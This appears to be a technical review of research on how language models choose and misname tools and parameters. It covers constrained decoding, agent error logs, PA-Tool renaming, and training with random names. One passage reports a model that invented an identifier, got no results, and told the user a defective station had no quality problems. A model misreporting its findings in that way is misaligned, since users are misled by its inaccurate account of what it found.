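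The results are less consistent elsewhere. On Math500, a set of harder problems, changing only the enforced name clearly affected two of the seven models, and both became less accurate. When Le repeated the GSM8K test with some randomness in token choice, the effect in the DeepSeek model went from +6.4 points to −13.4, but the largest gain and the largest loss in the table hardly changed.

Le's experiment is good evidence that an enforced field name can affect the value after it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of familiarity, because the two names differ in length and one is an explicit instruction. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test for tool calls, with a familiar and an unfamiliar parameter name that mean the same thing.

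### Whether enforcement makes answers less accurate

Researchers disagree about whether grammars make models worse at the task itself. Much of the disagreement comes from studies that compare ordinary answers with structured ones, which changes both the prompt and the decoding. *The Format Tax* measures the two effects separately. Across six open models and several reasoning tests, asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing the format with a grammar lowered it by another 1.6 points.

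The second loss is consistent with the proof because the models wrote their reasoning inside the structured output, so the grammar could change the reasoning as well as the final answer. Most of the loss disappeared when a model first answered freely and then converted its answer to the required format.

Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format but no grammar enforced it. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, also did well with an enforced JSON grammar, but its accuracy on maths problems fell by 59 points with an enforced XML grammar because it wrote placeholders about solving the problems instead of solving them. The researchers suspect that its training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

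Nguyen and colleagues compared output with and without an enforced grammar, using the same prompt and required format. Their grammars specified the format and some facts about the answer, such as its length. Accuracy almost always stayed the same or improved with the grammar. In the most extreme case, Gemma2-9B went from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K, because almost none of its output had parsed without the grammar. That gain is weak evidence about the model's ability at maths. The scoring also rejected valid JSON inside a formatted code block, which many programs would accept.

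Adding facts about the answer to the grammar usually helped more than enforcing the format alone. In one task, models joined the last letters of four names. A grammar that required exactly four letters raised Llama3-8B's accuracy by 17.4 points, while one that enforced only the format made no difference. Some of these gains came from simple repairs, such as removing spaces between letters. A list of tool names also gives information about the answer, so enforcing it could help more than enforcing JSON alone.

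The evidence suggests that enforcement does little harm to a short answer if the model can reason freely beforehand and the grammar allows every acceptable reply. It does not directly show whether the same is true of tool calls. *The Format Tax* warns against applying its results to function calling, where the grammar restricts the content of the answer as well as its format. A badly designed grammar can even make tool calls impossible. Janghoon Lee describes a JSON grammar that forbade the bracket some models need to open a tool call.

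Enforcement can also be slow. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) tested small models and found that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as an optimised prompt and produced less accurate output. The two approaches used different prompts, however, so the difference in accuracy isn't due to the grammar alone.

### Strict modes in commercial models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding through their own interfaces. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed and tested these modes in February 2026, when OpenAI called its version Structured Outputs, Google used the term response schema, and Anthropic used JSON outputs. Each supported only part of JSON Schema. Anthropic did not allow recursive schemas, which refer to themselves, and rejected schemas above a certain complexity. Google warned that it might reject very large or deeply nested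 schemas. OpenAI documented a delay when its system first processed a new schema.

Ferguson and colleagues asked six models from these companies to extract information from 35 documents, such as credit agreements and research papers, into JSON. They first put the schema in the prompt, then repeated the test with each company's strict mode. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, although a grammar should raise it.

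Most of this drop came from the résumé schema, which every provider's strict mode rejected. Without enforcement, 26 of the 42 outputs for that schema were valid; with enforcement, the total number of valid outputs across all schemas fell by 30. The rejections are limits of the providers' software and don't show that the grammars made the models less capable.

Accuracy fell in one test of strict mode and rose in another. On credit agreements, GPT-5 filled in 86.9% of fields correctly with the schema in the prompt and 70.0% in strict mode. There were only ten agreements, and an invalid output scored zero on all 13 of its fields, so two failed documents could explain the entire drop. On research papers, GPT-5.2 improved from 6.2% to 51.0%. Strict mode also removed the schema from the prompt, so neither change can be attributed to the grammar alone.

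These schemas were much more demanding than most tool definitions. The largest had 369 fields, and no model produced valid output for it with or without strict mode. The email tool has only three parameters, so a strict mode is more likely to accept its schema. If strict mode does reject a schema, the developer has to simplify it or do without enforcement, in which case the model can write send_email again.

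## Naming errors recorded in working agents and live interfaces

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately created a conflict between a supplied name and a familiar one. Records from working agents show which naming errors occur without that setup. But these records usually contain only the call and the error message, not how strongly the model already favored a familiar name. They can show that a model wrote a name that didn't exist, but seldom that it did so because the name was familiar.

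### Schema errors in coding agents

In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) checked a large set of failed tool calls by hand. They started with 80,036 public runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model fix bugs in Python projects by running commands and editing files. They kept at most one successful and one failed run for each bug, which left 4,398 runs with 120,801 tool calls.

Software first picked out calls that had produced certain kinds of error. Two of the researchers then judged each one separately, looking at the project's files as they stood just before the call, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed that 9,595 calls, or 7.9% of the total, relied on something untrue, such as a file that did not exist. The two judges agreed on the type of mistake in 95.6% of the calls.

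| What the call got wrong | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A file or folder | 4,157 | 43.3% |
| A Python package, module or function | 4,023 | 41.9% |
| The tool-call schema | 1,220 | 12.7% |
| The state of the editor, such as which file was open | 191 | 2.0% |
| A software version | 4 | 0.04% |

Schema errors made up about 1% of all calls. They came from only 101 runs, an average of 12 each, so a few agents probably repeated the same mistake many times. All but 14 of these errors occurred in runs that failed to fix the bug.

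Even that 1% does not measure how often agents invented names. In one example, an agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200. The command accepts only a search term and a file name, so it looked for a file called 100. Its inputs are positional, so there was no parameter name to get wrong. The classification also has no category for calls to nonexistent tools.

Familiarity may have played a larger part in the wrong guesses about files and Python names. One agent tried to import `DVC` from the package `dvc`, which contained no such name. Another wrote `env` where the module contained only `Env`. Both look like guesses based on common naming conventions. However, the right names were in project files that the agents may not have read, so these errors don't show a model overriding a definition in its prompt.

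The runs date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of current error rates. Shan and colleagues also collected 1,401 bad calls from failed runs of four agents, and only 49 (3.5%) broke a tool's schema.

Automatic counts can cover more activity but reveal less about causes. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, reports how often each tool returns an error in records of coding agents. Two of Claude's tools, ExitPlanMode and AskUserQuestion, fail far more often than the most heavily used ones. Both are part of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, so unfamiliar names are an unlikely reason. Unfamiliar names are most likely among outside tools connected through MCP, a standard for adding such tools, but the project combines all of these into a single entry, which hides any differences between them.

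### Wrong names that produce no error message

A wrong name does not always cause a visible failure. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on live commercial data services, including one that searches for people by job and employer. The models sometimes altered a parameter's name, for example by dropping a bracketed suffix. The researchers logged these changes, corrected the names and reran the calls so that a wrong name would not be mistaken for a wrong value.

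That made sense for a study of values, but they published no count of the altered names. Dropping the brackets could be a shift towards a more conventional spelling or just a copying mistake. The log shows only that such changes happen on live services.

Li and colleagues also sent five services a parameter that was not in the schema. One rejected it, and the other four ignored it and returned normal results. A developer who checked only error messages would have missed the invented name in those four cases.

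Services can also silently ignore badly formatted values. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when the range was written "51,200", as the service required. With "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no range. The service reported success both times. Error logs can therefore undercount mistakes, by an amount that depends on how strict each service is.

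### Invented values under correct names

The models in the same study differed in how they treated parameters they had no information about. One service's full schema had twenty parameters, including a marker for the next page of results, which is not available before the first search. Two models filled in a parameter of this kind in every call (58 of 58 and 67 of 67), while five others never did (0 of 72). One model put an asterisk in every parameter it was shown, although the schema mentioned no such wildcard.

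The tasks needed three parameters, but the models filled in an average of 5.4. When Li and colleagues showed them only the three relevant parameters, the average fell to 3.0. The models used the supplied names but made up the values, so their errors suggest a habit of completing every field rather than a preference for other names.

In a test of industrial software reported in *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026), Qwen3-32B answered 72 questions about six simulated operations, such as an aircraft parts factory and a warehouse. The model made up 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%) when parameters accepted any text, but none when the schema listed the permitted identifiers.

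In one case, a user asked about the bonding station, whose identifier was S4. The model wrote BOND-1, and the database returned nothing. The model then reported that the station had no quality problems, although it had the highest rate of defect reports on the line. Chethan is inconsistent about how often this happened. The text includes 27 empty results among the 31 invented identifiers, but the results table lists the two separately.

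BOND-1 follows a common naming convention, like send_email. But the model had to guess, because it was never told that the station was called S4. The 43% therefore measures what happens when a schema leaves out necessary information, and it is little evidence of how often a model ignores information that is there.

The live services allow a closer comparison, because some descriptions listed the accepted values and others did not. One service's description gave "valid" as the value for what users called "verified" email addresses, and the models wrote "valid" in all 23 calls. When users asked for "catch-all" addresses, the models wrote the service's term, accept_all, in 22 of 23 calls.

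The description of the department parameter gave only one example, "executive". Models tried reasonable terms that the service did not accept, such as "engineering", and all 88 attempts failed. After Li and colleagues added the accepted terms to the schema as a fixed list, none of 89 attempts failed.

In these tests, models readily replaced the user's word with the service's word once they could see the service's word. This is evidence against the idea that models usually prefer familiar wording. The result may not apply to tool names, though, because choosing from a short list of values is simpler than finding an oddly named tool among several, and the accepted values were mostly ordinary words. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company whose gateway passed on the calls.

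### Tools that belong to another product

Habit is a more likely explanation when a model calls a tool that exists, but in a different product. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a test of tool use based on problems that developers reported on GitHub. One of the problems left for a future version is "ghost tools", which are calls to tools that are not on the list the model was given, often related tools from a sibling library. The paper cites two reports of this, one from the craft-agents-oss project and one from adk-python.

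Two reports can show that the problem exists, but not that the missing tool often comes from a related library. Another report in the collection describes an error with a different cause, where the model copied a user's misspelling into a tool name and the program crashed. Short summaries of such reports can also mislead. When Zhou and colleagues rechecked the evidence for their main list, they replaced two reports that described other problems.

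Microsoft (2026) describes a similar habit in agents that set up new software projects. They choose an old command-line tool with ten years of published examples over a replacement with a few months' worth, and the company says several of its teams have seen this. But in its account, the agents rely on memory and never look up the new documentation. As with BOND-1, no supplied definition conflicts with the habit.

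The strongest field evidence that models prefer familiar names comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, examined public logs of gpt-oss-120b fixing software bugs. The model called apply_patch 860 times, although the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) did not define it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a file-editing tool with that name. When Mavrin added the Codex version to the harness, the failures stopped.

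Mavrin also tested which tools the model called when it had no tool definitions, prompting it with 651 passages of reasoning from agent logs. The model called container.exec 4.8% of the time, repo_browser.print_tree 3.4% and repo_browser.apply_patch 1.2%. These names most likely came from training, though some passages may have hinted at them.

The sample provides little evidence about apply_patch itself. The 1.2% rate is about eight calls, and the sampled name has a prefix that the name in the logs lacks. Many of the passages had nothing to do with editing files, so the low rate doesn't show that the preference is weak, and it can't be used as a measure of how strong the model's prior is.

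Mavrin then asked the model which repo_browser tools it knew. It named more than 170, most of them in under 2% of its answers. It mentioned delete_file in 8.8% of answers but never called it in the tests without definitions. It mentioned apply_patch in only 2.5% of answers but did call it. Asking a model which tools it knows is therefore less reliable than recording which ones it calls.

This case also differs from the email example because Mavrin supplied a missing tool. A test of naming would have offered the same tool under two names. The logs show that gpt-oss tries to call apply_patch when it is absent, but not whether the model would have used an equivalent editor with another name.

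### Extra fields in an editing tool

In July 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher reported in *Better Models* that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes misused the editing tool in Pi, a coding agent from outside Anthropic, in a way that older models had not. The tool takes a list of edits, each with an oldText field for the text to replace and a newText field for its replacement. The models filled in both correctly, then sometimes added a field that was not in the schema, such as requireUnique, matchCase or oldText2. Pi rejected these calls.

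The problem appeared in long sessions in which the model had already read files and worked out what was wrong, but not in response to a simple request to edit a file. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the session halved that rate, and Anthropic's strict mode eliminated the failures.

Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models with Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code's editing tool uses the names old_string and new_string and has one optional field, replace_all. It also accepts several alternative parameter names and silently discards unknown fields. A model trained with such a tool could make a slightly wrong call, still complete its task and receive the same reward, so training would do little to stop it from adding fields.

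The errors only partly fit an explanation based on familiar names. If the models were falling back on Claude Code's names, they should have written old_string instead of oldText, or added replace_all. But they copied Pi's names and invented various new ones. Ronacher suggests that the models learned to expect one optional field after an edit but had no learned name for it in Pi's format. If so, the habit concerns the structure of the call rather than any particular name.

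The extra fields appeared just after a long passage of replacement text, where the model had to either close the edit or continue it, so the difficulty of that choice may be another cause. Older Claude models faced the same choice without this problem, so difficulty alone cannot explain the change. But Anthropic has not published the training details that would confirm Ronacher's account, and the 20% comes from a single session.

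### Advice to keep the format used in training

These reports have led some developers to recommend giving each model the tools it knows from training. OpenAI already advises this for gpt-oss's browser and Python tools. Mavrin recommends it more generally, after gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% on a set of bug-fixing tasks using the tools and message format from its training. OpenAI had published a score of 60.7%, which nobody had independently reproduced. However, Mavrin changed the tools and message format together, so the score does not show how much the tool names contributed.

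The model called the restored tools reliably only after Mavrin moved their definitions from the developer's message, where OpenAI's guide recommends putting them, to the system message, which comes first. It then called print_tree for 98.6% of prompts that asked it to explore a project, compared with 29.4% when it had no definitions.

A product that supports models from several companies must maintain several versions of the same tool to follow this advice. Willison (2026) notes that Claude's editor searches for text and replaces it, while OpenAI trains its models to use apply_patch. He asks whether independent coding agents should include both and choose between them based on the model. Even one company's formats can differ. Anthropic's developer guide *Text editor tool* documents an editor with a str_replace command, but Ronacher notes that Claude Code uses a different format.

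The code editor Cursor already appears to give different models different tools. In a forum post titled *Core cursor tools list available to different models HIGHLY inconsistent*, a user complains that some models have apply_patch and others do not. The user gave Gemini 3 Pro the tool's schema, copied from GPT-5.1, but Gemini's attempt to call the tool failed. A log of that session would show Gemini calling an unavailable tool by a name from another company's product, even though the user had supplied that name.

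## Trials of renaming the schema to suit the model

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the schema it reads. Cursor, the code editor company, describes doing this by hand. OpenAI's Codex models learn to work through a command line, so Cursor made the names and definitions of its tools more like those of command-line programs such as rg, which searches text. It made the change for every model it supports. It also added instructions to use tools instead of commands, so its account doesn't show the effect of the new names alone.

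PA-Tool automates the choice of names. Lee and colleagues presented it at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics as a remedy for small models that invent tool names. The software collects names that the model writes for a tool, picks the one the model writes most consistently, and puts it in the schema. The model and the tool descriptions stay the same.

### How PA-Tool chooses a name

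PA-Tool shows the model a tool's description without its name and has it write a name 32 times, at a temperature of 0.4. For a parameter, the prompt also includes the name and description of its tool. The model sees no user request at this stage, whereas models in the test by Qi and colleagues saw one and wrote whole calls without a tool list.

Each sampled name s then gets a peakedness score φ(s), which counts the other samples with nearly the same spelling:

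τ = α × ℓ

φ(s) = number of other samples whose edit distance from s is at most τ

Here ℓ is the number of characters in the longest sampled name, and α is 0.2 by default. The edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one name into the other. PA-Tool chooses the name with the highest score. If several names tie, it takes the one closest to the greedy name, which is the name the model produces when it always picks the most probable token.

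Suppose there were only five samples for the email tool: send_email twice, and send_mail, email_sender and dispatch_message once each. The longest name, dispatch_message, has 16 characters, so the threshold τ is 3.2. Each copy of send_email scores 2 because it has two close neighbours, the other copy and send_mail, which is one edit away. send_mail also scores 2 because it is close to both copies of send_email. The other two names have no close neighbours and score 0. If the greedy name is send_email, that breaks the tie and send_email goes into the schema.

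Two tools with similar descriptions can end up with the same name. The tool with the higher peakedness for that name keeps it, and the other moves to its next candidate. This repeats until every name is unique. Such collisions affected less than 6% of names. PA-Tool stores the result as a dictionary, which lets software translate the model's calls back into the original names. Building the dictionary took 8 to 16 seconds for a benchmark with hundreds of tools.

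Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with a tool called DietTool. The samples included diet_tracker five times and diet_insights four times, and the greedy name was nutri_guide. PA-Tool chose diet_insights, with a peakedness of 4, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a tighter cluster of similar names. But by the published formula, each of the five copies of diet_tracker scores at least 4, so diet_insights can at best have tied with diet_tracker.

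### Results by model

The main tests used four small models on RoTBench and MetaTool. Each cell shows accuracy with the original names, then with PA-Tool's.

| Model | RoTBench, one tool | MetaTool, similar tools | MetaTool, user scenarios | MetaTool, no suitable tool | MetaTool, several tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 → 18.1% | 48.7 → 50.0% | 55.3 → 58.8% | 83.6 → 86.2% | 75.1 → 72.6% |
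| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 → 55.2% | 59.6 → 64.1% | 74.4 → 78.4% | 78.3 → 88.2% | 78.3 → 84.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 56.2 → 62.9% | 55.0 → 65.7% | 58.6 → 67.7% | 43.6 → 60.6% | 79.1 → 80.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 58.1 → 68.6% | 61.5 → 70.4% | 73.9 → 79.9% | 53.5 → 66.0% | 78.7 → 88.3% |

Accuracy rose in 19 of the 20 comparisons. RoTBench is small, so its gains were only 6 to 11 requests per model. The new names helped less with parameters, since the share of RoTBench requests with the right set of parameters rose by only one to three points.

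On RoTBench, Lee and colleagues also changed the tool names and the parameter names separately. In Llama3.1-8B, changing only the tool names raised tool selection by 4.8 points, changing only the parameter names lowered it by 1.9, and changing both raised it by 10.5. There is no obvious reason for the two changes to reinforce each other so strongly, and with so few requests, some of this is probably due to chance.

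### How many invented names disappeared

If PA-Tool works as intended, most of the errors it removes should be invented names. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini classify Llama3.1-8B's errors on MetaTool. Errors classified as invented names, which they call schema misalignment, fell by 80.0%. Wrong choices of a listed tool with a similar function fell by 24.0%, and choices of an unrelated tool fell by 18.8%.

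The 80% figure probably covers more than invented names. GPT-4.1-mini's instructions also let it apply the schema misalignment label to a tool whose name merely resembled the correct one, and that could be a listed tool chosen by mistake. Other evidence is mixed on how much invented names mattered. Replacing each unlisted name with the closest listed one raised this model's scores by at most 0.3 points, so it either rarely invented names or invented ones that weren't closest to the right tool's name. On similar tools, a grammar that made invented names impossible cut the gain from renaming from 8.9 points to 3.5. The remaining 3.5 points probably came from better choices between listed tools.

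On τ-Bench, where a model handles a simulated shop's customer service over many turns, the same kind of error fell by only 15%, from 115 cases to 98. Llama3.1-8B completed 11.1% of the tasks, up from 9.7%. The effect may have been smaller because customer service tools tend to have plain names like cancel_order, which leave less to improve than MetaTool's many opaque product names, such as Figlet and ad4mat.

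### Larger and newer models

Lee and colleagues tried eight more models. This table gives the average change across the five measures above, calculated from their published scores.

| Group | Models | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Small models in the main test | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, Llama3.2-3B, Llama3.1-8B | +6.7 |
| Other small models | Ministral-8B, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | +1.4 |
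| Larger models | Llama3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash | +2.1 |
| Small models that reason in writing | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | +1.4 |

Lee and colleagues expected larger models to gain less because, they say, these models already make fewer naming errors. But size only partly explains the gains, since the second group of small models gained less than the larger ones. Gains also varied widely between individual models. GPT-4.1-mini gained 12.1 points on requests that needed several tools, while Llama3.3-70B gained nothing on average.

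Newer open models may need this remedy less. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, rewrote tool schemas in 31 ways without changing what the tools could do. Opaque function names hurt the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested, but not the larger ones. They also looked for calls that broke the schema but would have done the right thing if the software had accepted them. Two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-12B made almost no such calls.

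Liu and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with that of Qi and colleagues, who found that renaming one tool raised Qwen3.5-9B's error rate by 28 points. One difference is that Liu and colleagues returned an error message after each invalid call and let the model try again. A model that first called send_email, received the error and then called msg_dispatch would count as a success.

### Renaming after fine-tuning

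Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B by training it further on about 2,500 MetaTool examples, then tested it on RoTBench and on the 20% of MetaTool they had set aside.

| Training and names | RoTBench, one tool | MetaTool, similar tools | MetaTool, user scenarios | MetaTool, no suitable tool | MetaTool, several tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, original names | 58.1% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 55.1% | 79.8% |
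| No fine-tuning, new names | 68.6% | 72.7% | 75.9% | 67.2% | 89.9% |
| Fine-tuned, original names | 61.0% | 71.2% | 77.6% | 57.1% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned, new names | 65.7% | 72.7% | 80.8% | 57.1% | 89.9% |

Renaming alone beat fine-tuning alone on four of the five measures. Renaming also helped the fine-tuned model on four of the five, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the training left the model's naming preferences partly intact. However, the new names didn't help the fine-tuned model recognise when no tool was suitable, and it did worse on RoTBench with them than the model without fine-tuning did with the same names. Doubling the training data didn't change these results much. In two fine-tuned Qwen models, the new names did improve recognition that no tool was suitable, by four to five points.

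### Whether peakedness measures familiarity

PA-Tool borrows its measure from research on leaked test questions. In *Generalization or Memorization*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to tell from a model's answers alone whether it had seen a test question in training. They reasoned that a model that had memorised an answer would keep repeating it, even with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If each token has an average probability of 0.95, a given sequence of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so repeating a long answer suggests that the model has memorised it.

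The argument is much weaker for tool names. A name of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of 0.95³, or 86%, so a model will often repeat it even if it hasn't memorised anything. A description can also make one name obvious. If a tool is described as converting text into ASCII fonts, many samples will contain "ascii" and "convert" because those words are in the prompt.

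Even for long answers, peakedness can miss material that a model has learned. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, trained three small models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, on known test questions and then tried to detect this training. In the largest model, peakedness did noticeably better than chance in 7 of 27 conditions, while perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, did so in 26. Peakedness worked only when the model had memorised answers closely enough to repeat them. Lee and colleagues use it because it needs no access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

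To check that peakedness reflects familiarity, they trained four models on MetaTool's requests and tool schemas for a hundred passes, measuring peakedness at intervals. Peakedness rose in every model, by up to 25.8% in Llama3.2-3B. This shows that exposure to schemas can raise peakedness, but not that names with high peakedness beforehand were common in the original pretraining data, which the method's full name, Pretraining-Aligned Tool Schema Generation, implies. The sampled names could equally reflect habits from later training, such as those Ronacher suspects in newer Claude models.

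Drawing more samples did not produce better names, although it should give a more accurate estimate of peakedness. When Llama3.2-3B had to recognise that no tool was suitable, its accuracy was 60.6% with names chosen from 32 samples, 52.5% with 128 and 54.2% with 256. Lee and colleagues compared these settings on MetaTool, the benchmark they also used for most of their results, so the default of 32 may make the method look slightly better than it is.

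As a further check, the table shows how accuracy changes with simpler ways of choosing a name, across the four main models and MetaTool's four tasks. These changes are again calculated from the published scores.

| Source of the new names | Average change, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy name | −0.4 | −11.7 to +7.1 |
| Most frequent sampled name | +6.0 | −2.1 to +22.1 |
| Name written by people | +3.9 | −6.5 to +11.6 |
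| PA-Tool | +6.6 | −2.5 to +17.0 |

Picking the most frequent name did nearly as well as PA-Tool on average and beat it in 8 of the 16 comparisons. On RoTBench, PA-Tool did better with all four models, by 2 to 5 points. Grouping similar spellings seems to add a little, but most of the benefit comes from sampling many names and picking a common one.

The failure of greedy names is harder to explain. A greedy name is close to what a model would write by default, so if familiarity is what helps, greedy names should help about as much as the others. Lee and colleagues point out that generating a single name means exploring fewer options, but a model should not need alternatives to a highly familiar name.

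### Names borrowed from another model

Models don't all prefer the same names. If matching a model's preferences matters, each model should do best with the names it generated itself. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving two Llama models names from other models. The middle column averages the three MetaTool tasks that have a correct tool.

| Model tested and source of names | Tasks with a suitable tool | No suitable tool |
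|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, own names | +7.1 | +17.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B, names from Llama3.1-8B | +6.4 | +23.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B, names from Qwen2.5-7B | +3.0 | +21.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B, names from Qwen2.5-3B | +1.7 | +24.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, own names | +8.2 | +12.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, names from Llama3.2-3B | +6.7 | −2.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B, names from Qwen2.5-7B | +5.3 | +0.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, names from Qwen2.5-3B | +5.2 | +1.2 |

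On tasks with a suitable tool, both Llama models did best with names they had written themselves, next best with names from the other Llama model, and worst with names from Qwen. The Qwen names may have done worst because the Llama models write better names. A difference in quality can't explain why each Llama model did better with its own names than with the other's, but that advantage was only 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger, which could be due to chance.

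Most of the gain on these tasks therefore doesn't depend on matching the names to one particular model. Lee and colleagues suggest that models share many naming conventions because they train on similar text. The borrowed names could also have helped because they were clearer than the originals.

For requests with no suitable tool, neither the model's own habits nor clearer names can explain the results of both Llama models. Llama3.2-3B gained 17 points with its own names, the largest gain in the main test, but it gained 22 to 24 points with every borrowed set. A habit of writing familiar names should also matter less here, since no name on the list is correct, while clearer names could help a model recognize that no listed tool is suitable. However, Llama3.1-8B gained substantially only with its own names.

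### Familiarity or clarity

Three annotators with experience in software development preferred PA-Tool's names, generated by Llama3.1-8B, to the originals. The new names scored 3.41 out of 5 for ease of understanding, on a scale starting at 1, which was 0.69 higher than the originals. In direct comparisons, the annotators chose the new name as easier to understand 52.3% of the time and the original 10.2%.

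Some of the original tool names gave very little information. For example, PA-Tool renamed "universal", which reads web pages and PDFs, to web_analyzer. But it also renamed ProductComparison to the vaguer compare_options, and ShoppingAssistant to cart_qr_generator.

Lee and colleagues present these ratings as evidence that developers would find the new names acceptable. But the ratings also weaken the claim that familiarity explains the gains, since a name that is clearer to people may also be clearer to a model. This possibility is supported by a test of names that two annotators with a background in software engineering wrote to be intuitive, without consulting any model. Those names produced an average gain of 3.9 points, more than half of PA-Tool's 6.6. However, intuitive names are often familiar too.

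Lee and colleagues don't address this objection directly. Their nearest reply is that PA-Tool's names matched or beat the human ones in 13 of the 16 comparisons. They also had each model rewrite its tool descriptions more clearly, and found that this and renaming had different strengths. With rewritten descriptions, Llama3.2-3B's accuracy on similar tools fell from 55.0% to 45.3%, whereas new names raised it to 65.7%. In Qwen2.5-3B, rewriting helped more than renaming on three of the four MetaTool tasks. However, the rewritten descriptions may have lost details, and making a description clearer is different from making a name clearer.

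The corrupted versions of RoTBench provide better evidence that clarity isn't the whole explanation. Llama3.1-8B chose the right tool for 58.1% of requests with the original names and for 31.9% when the names were reversed words or random characters. When the original names were shuffled among the tools, so that most pointed to the wrong function, accuracy was 48.6%. If only clarity mattered, the shuffled names should have done the most harm. Ordinary-looking names seem to help even when they mislead, although they are also easier to copy than reversed ones.

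Tests of recent commercial models provide evidence on the other side. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five such models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, sets of equivalent tools that differed in one respect. They measured how common each name was in public collections of tools, where 169 of 288 email tools are called send_email. A more common name made a statistically clear difference to which tool the models chose in only 6 of 29 estimates, though all six favoured the common name.

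Parameter names had a larger effect, which seemed to depend on what the names meant. When an email tool's "to" parameter was renamed "recipient_id", the models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one only 1% to 10% of the time. When it was renamed "receiver", they chose it 35% to 51% of the time, closer to an even split. The researchers suggest that "recipient_id" sounds like an account number rather than an email address. The difference disappeared when both tools described the field in the same way, which supports meaning over familiarity as the explanation. However, every name in this test was on the list the models were given, so the test measured which tool they preferred, not whether they would write an unfamiliar name correctly.

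To tell whether a new name helps because it is familiar or because it is clear, researchers would need pairs of new names that people find equally clear but that the model produces at very different rates. For the email tool, the pair might be send_email and transmit_email, if annotators rated them equally clear. Higher accuracy with send_email would then point to familiarity, and equal accuracy would point to clarity. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a related contrast by renaming a tool from Go to the more descriptive NavigateTo, so the clearer name is the less familiar one for an agent trained with the original.

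Lee and colleagues could run a rougher version of this test with data they already have. The annotators preferred neither name in about 37% of the judgements on ease of understanding. If PA-Tool's gains persist for the tools in those judgements, clarity is unlikely to be the reason for the gains.

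## Trials of retraining and of correction at run time

Renaming the schema works around a model's preference for familiar names without changing it. Someone with the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can retrain the model to rely less on familiar names or alter its internal computation as it runs. A developer with access only through a commercial interface can still check each call the model generates before running it.

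### Training with random names

Lin and colleagues trained their Hammer models in 2024 with name randomisation, which they call function masking. In each altered training example, random strings replace the names of the listed functions and parameters, and the correct answer changes to match. If send_email becomes x7Kq2 in the list, the model has to answer with x7Kq2. The method also randomises default parameter values and writes them into the descriptions.

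Because the strings are random, memorising them doesn't help. The model has to match the request to a description, then copy the string that goes with it. This gives it practice in reading descriptions and copying unfamiliar names. Lin and colleagues found that Hammer lost much less accuracy than xLAM-1B-fc when they randomised the names in a test. They credit the descriptions, but practice in copying could also help explain the result.

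One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of training with random names. xLAM-7B-fc and one version of Hammer both started from DeepSeek-Coder, a family of code models, and were trained on the same 60,000 examples. The Hammer version averaged 74.9 across five tests of choosing the right function and inputs, compared with 67.7 for xLAM. Its lead was largest on Nexus Raven (83.4 against 57.5) and Seal-Tools (93.2 against 76.9), but it scored 4 to 6 points lower than xLAM on both parts of API-Bank. Hammer was also trained on 7,500 examples with the correct function removed, to teach it when to make no call, so the random names may not account for the whole difference.

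To examine the names separately, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on Seal-Tools and varied the share of examples with random names. A large share slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on API-Bank, which the model had not trained on. One would expect this if names are a useful shortcut within one set of tools but misleading elsewhere.

A model that ignores names also loses the information they carry. The loss is small when descriptions are precise, but when tools had broad descriptions, the agents that Elder and colleagues tested completed almost no requests once numbered labels replaced the tools' names. Name randomisation therefore suits developers who write good descriptions, but it could make a model worse at using tools whose names are more informative than their descriptions.

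### Training on altered tool lists

RoTTuning, which Junjie Ye and colleagues introduced with RoTBench in 2024, trains a model on tool lists with corrupted names. Qi and colleagues applied it to two models and tested both on their six versions of each list. With this training, Llama-3.1-8B's tool-selection error rate after renaming fell from 50.4% to 35.3%, and its average error rate over the six versions fell from 41.4% to 35.8%.

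However, errors rose by 3.7 points when the tool kept its name but had a rewritten description, and by 5.1 points when the list included similar tools. RoTTuning's training data contains neither change. Perhaps the training made the model depend more on the wording of descriptions, but nobody has tested this.

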